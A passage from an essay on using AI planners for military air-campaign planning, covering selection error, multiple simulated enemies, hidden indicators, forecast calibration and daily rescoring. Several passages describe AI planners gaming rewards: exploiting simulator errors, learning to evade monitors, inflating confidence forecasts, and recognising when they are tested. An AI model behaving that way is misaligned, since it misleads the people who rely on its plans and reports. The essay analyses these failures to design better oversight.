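A staff could accept any plan that scores above a fixed level, then choose among the accepted plans at random or on other grounds, such as the risk to aircrews. In the example of equally good plans, if that level is 34 per cent, one standard deviation above the true figure, the accepted plans will appear to offer about 38 per cent on average, whether the machine wrote 100 plans or 10,000. They still look better than they are, a problem that economists have called *The Satisficer's Curse*, but generating more plans no longer increases the overestimate.

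The staff gives up some good plans in exchange. When true worth varies as much as the errors do, the best-scoring of 100 plans has a true worth of 1.8, compared with about 1.1 for a random choice from roughly the top sixth.

A threshold for success might have helped in Anbar in 2006, where praise for finding weapons caches gave Marine units a reason to keep searching for more. An officer who has met a reasonable threshold can turn to work he knows matters more, but a machine planner lacks that knowledge unless someone trained it in. If the easiest way to meet the threshold is to exploit an error in the simulator, the planner may do so every time.

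### Several enemies

The controllers of Millennium Challenge in 2002 assumed that the enemy would replace its lost radio links with satellite phones. A planner that faces only one simulated enemy depends on a similar assumption. Its developers could simulate three enemies: one with generators only in the depot, one with generators buried at every site, and one whose crews switch off their radars and wait for the bombers. If the air defence plan scores 35 per cent against the first enemy but 8 and 10 per cent against the other two, the staff knows to seek intelligence on backup generators and radar crews' tactics before it attacks.

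Averaging several models also reduces selection error. Averaging four models with independent errors halves the typical error, so the top plan of 100 looks 1.25 standard deviations too good instead of 2.5. If all four share half of the variance in their errors, the figure is still about 2. Rival models are therefore most useful when different people build them from different theories, which takes time and money. Four enemy models written by one language model may share so many errors that averaging them helps little.

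Ranking plans by their worst result also favours plans that risk little and achieve little. And if the toy model in *Physics of RL* is right, training against more varied enemies could encourage reward-seeking. Developers could reduce that danger by keeping some enemies only for testing. Simulated enemies can't easily replace human red teams. Van Riper knew he was in an exercise, wanted to win it, and used couriers and signal lamps that his controllers had not provided for. A simulated enemy can improvise like this only if its builders let it invent new methods. But developers can easily run a thousand games against it, and no one has to restart a game because troops are waiting to land.

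### Keeping some indicators back

In Vietnam, advisers knew that officials watched the hamlet grades and that lowering one could bring an investigation. Developers can keep a similar incentive from distorting an indicator by leaving it out of the planner's training. Suppose the planner is trained to reduce simulated radar emissions, while the developers also record how often missile crews fire at decoy drones. If emissions fall during training but the crews shoot at as many decoys as before, the planner has learned to quiet the radars without disabling the network.

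An indicator becomes less reliable as a check each time someone uses it to make a choice. If developers build twenty equally good planners and keep the one that scores best on the hidden indicator, its score will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high. Using the indicator in the training reward is worse. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn that a monitor whose output affects the reward may stop detecting cheating later in training, because the model learns to cheat in ways the monitor misses. They instead confine what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, then remove those parameters after training. This worked in their experiments, which used only small models and simple monitors.

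It is easier to keep a scoring measure secret from software than from a headquarters, where officers talk to each other. But a language model may have been trained on the published assessment manuals and could infer that the score counts missile launches. It may also recognise that it is being tested. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions of an open model that differ only by about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version's outputs stated about twice as often that it was being tested.

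### Stated confidence

After the first night's bombing, Halutz reportedly told his prime minister that Israel had won the war. If he had been required to give a probability that rocket fire would stop within a week, his staff could have checked his forecast. A machine planner can attach a probability and a date to every effect it predicts.

The Brier score, on which lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If an effect has a true chance of 60 per cent, the expected score is 0.24 for a forecast of 60 per cent and 0.33 for a forecast of 90 per cent. But if the staff also uses the planner's forecasts to choose between plans, inflating the forecast to 90 per cent improves its proposal's chances. It is safer to have one system write the plans and another forecast their effects. Forecast accuracy shouldn't count towards a plan's score either, because the effects of a useless plan, such as bombing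 an empty field, are very easy to forecast.

Confidence also helps to rank plans. Suppose true worth averages 0, with a spread of 1. A familiar plan scores 2, with a typical error of 0.5, and an unusual plan scores 3, with a typical error of 2. After the staff corrects for error, the familiar plan has an estimated worth of 1.6 and the unusual one 0.6. This correction will also lead the staff to reject some unusual plans that would have worked, although surprising plans are one reason to use a machine.

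An officer may overstate his confidence to protect his career, because saying 60 per cent can look weak beside a colleague who says 90. Software doesn't have that motive, but it could learn the same habit if the people judging its plans during training prefer confident ones. A developer can at least check whether the planner's answers are consistent by asking fresh copies the same question a hundred times in different words, which wouldn't work with an officer because he would remember his first answer.

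### Scoring again after the first night

In Lebanon in 2006, Israel's government was warned early that the bombing would soon achieve little more, but it put off changing the plan for weeks. A machine planner could rescore its plan every morning, using a new estimate of what the enemy has and is doing.

Suppose the planner starts with a 70 per cent chance that the radar sites have no buried generators. If there are none, there is a 95 per cent chance that radar emissions will fall sharply after the substations burn. If there are generators, the chance is 30 per cent, because some crews will switch off to hide. A sharp fall raises the planner's estimate that there are no generators by only 18 points, to 88 per cent. If emissions continue as before, the estimate drops by 56 points, to 14 per cent, and the staff should look for other targets.

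The staff should also expect a later, independent estimate to rate the chosen plan lower. If the best of 100 equally good plans was first estimated at 46 per cent and an independent estimate now puts it at 26, the drop does not necessarily mean that the enemy did something unexpected. The first figure was too high because the planner chose the plan for its high estimate. A second, independent simulator could reveal this before the strike, but someone would have to build and run it.

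Waiting for observations takes time, aircrews may be lost in the meantime, and the enemy can stage what the staff sees. Software can abandon a plan without the embarrassment a general would face after announcing a victory, but a person still has to approve the change. The staff also observes only the plan it carries out. If the simulator overrated that plan, the staff may discover the mistake during the war, but plans it underrated keep their low scores because nobody carries them out.
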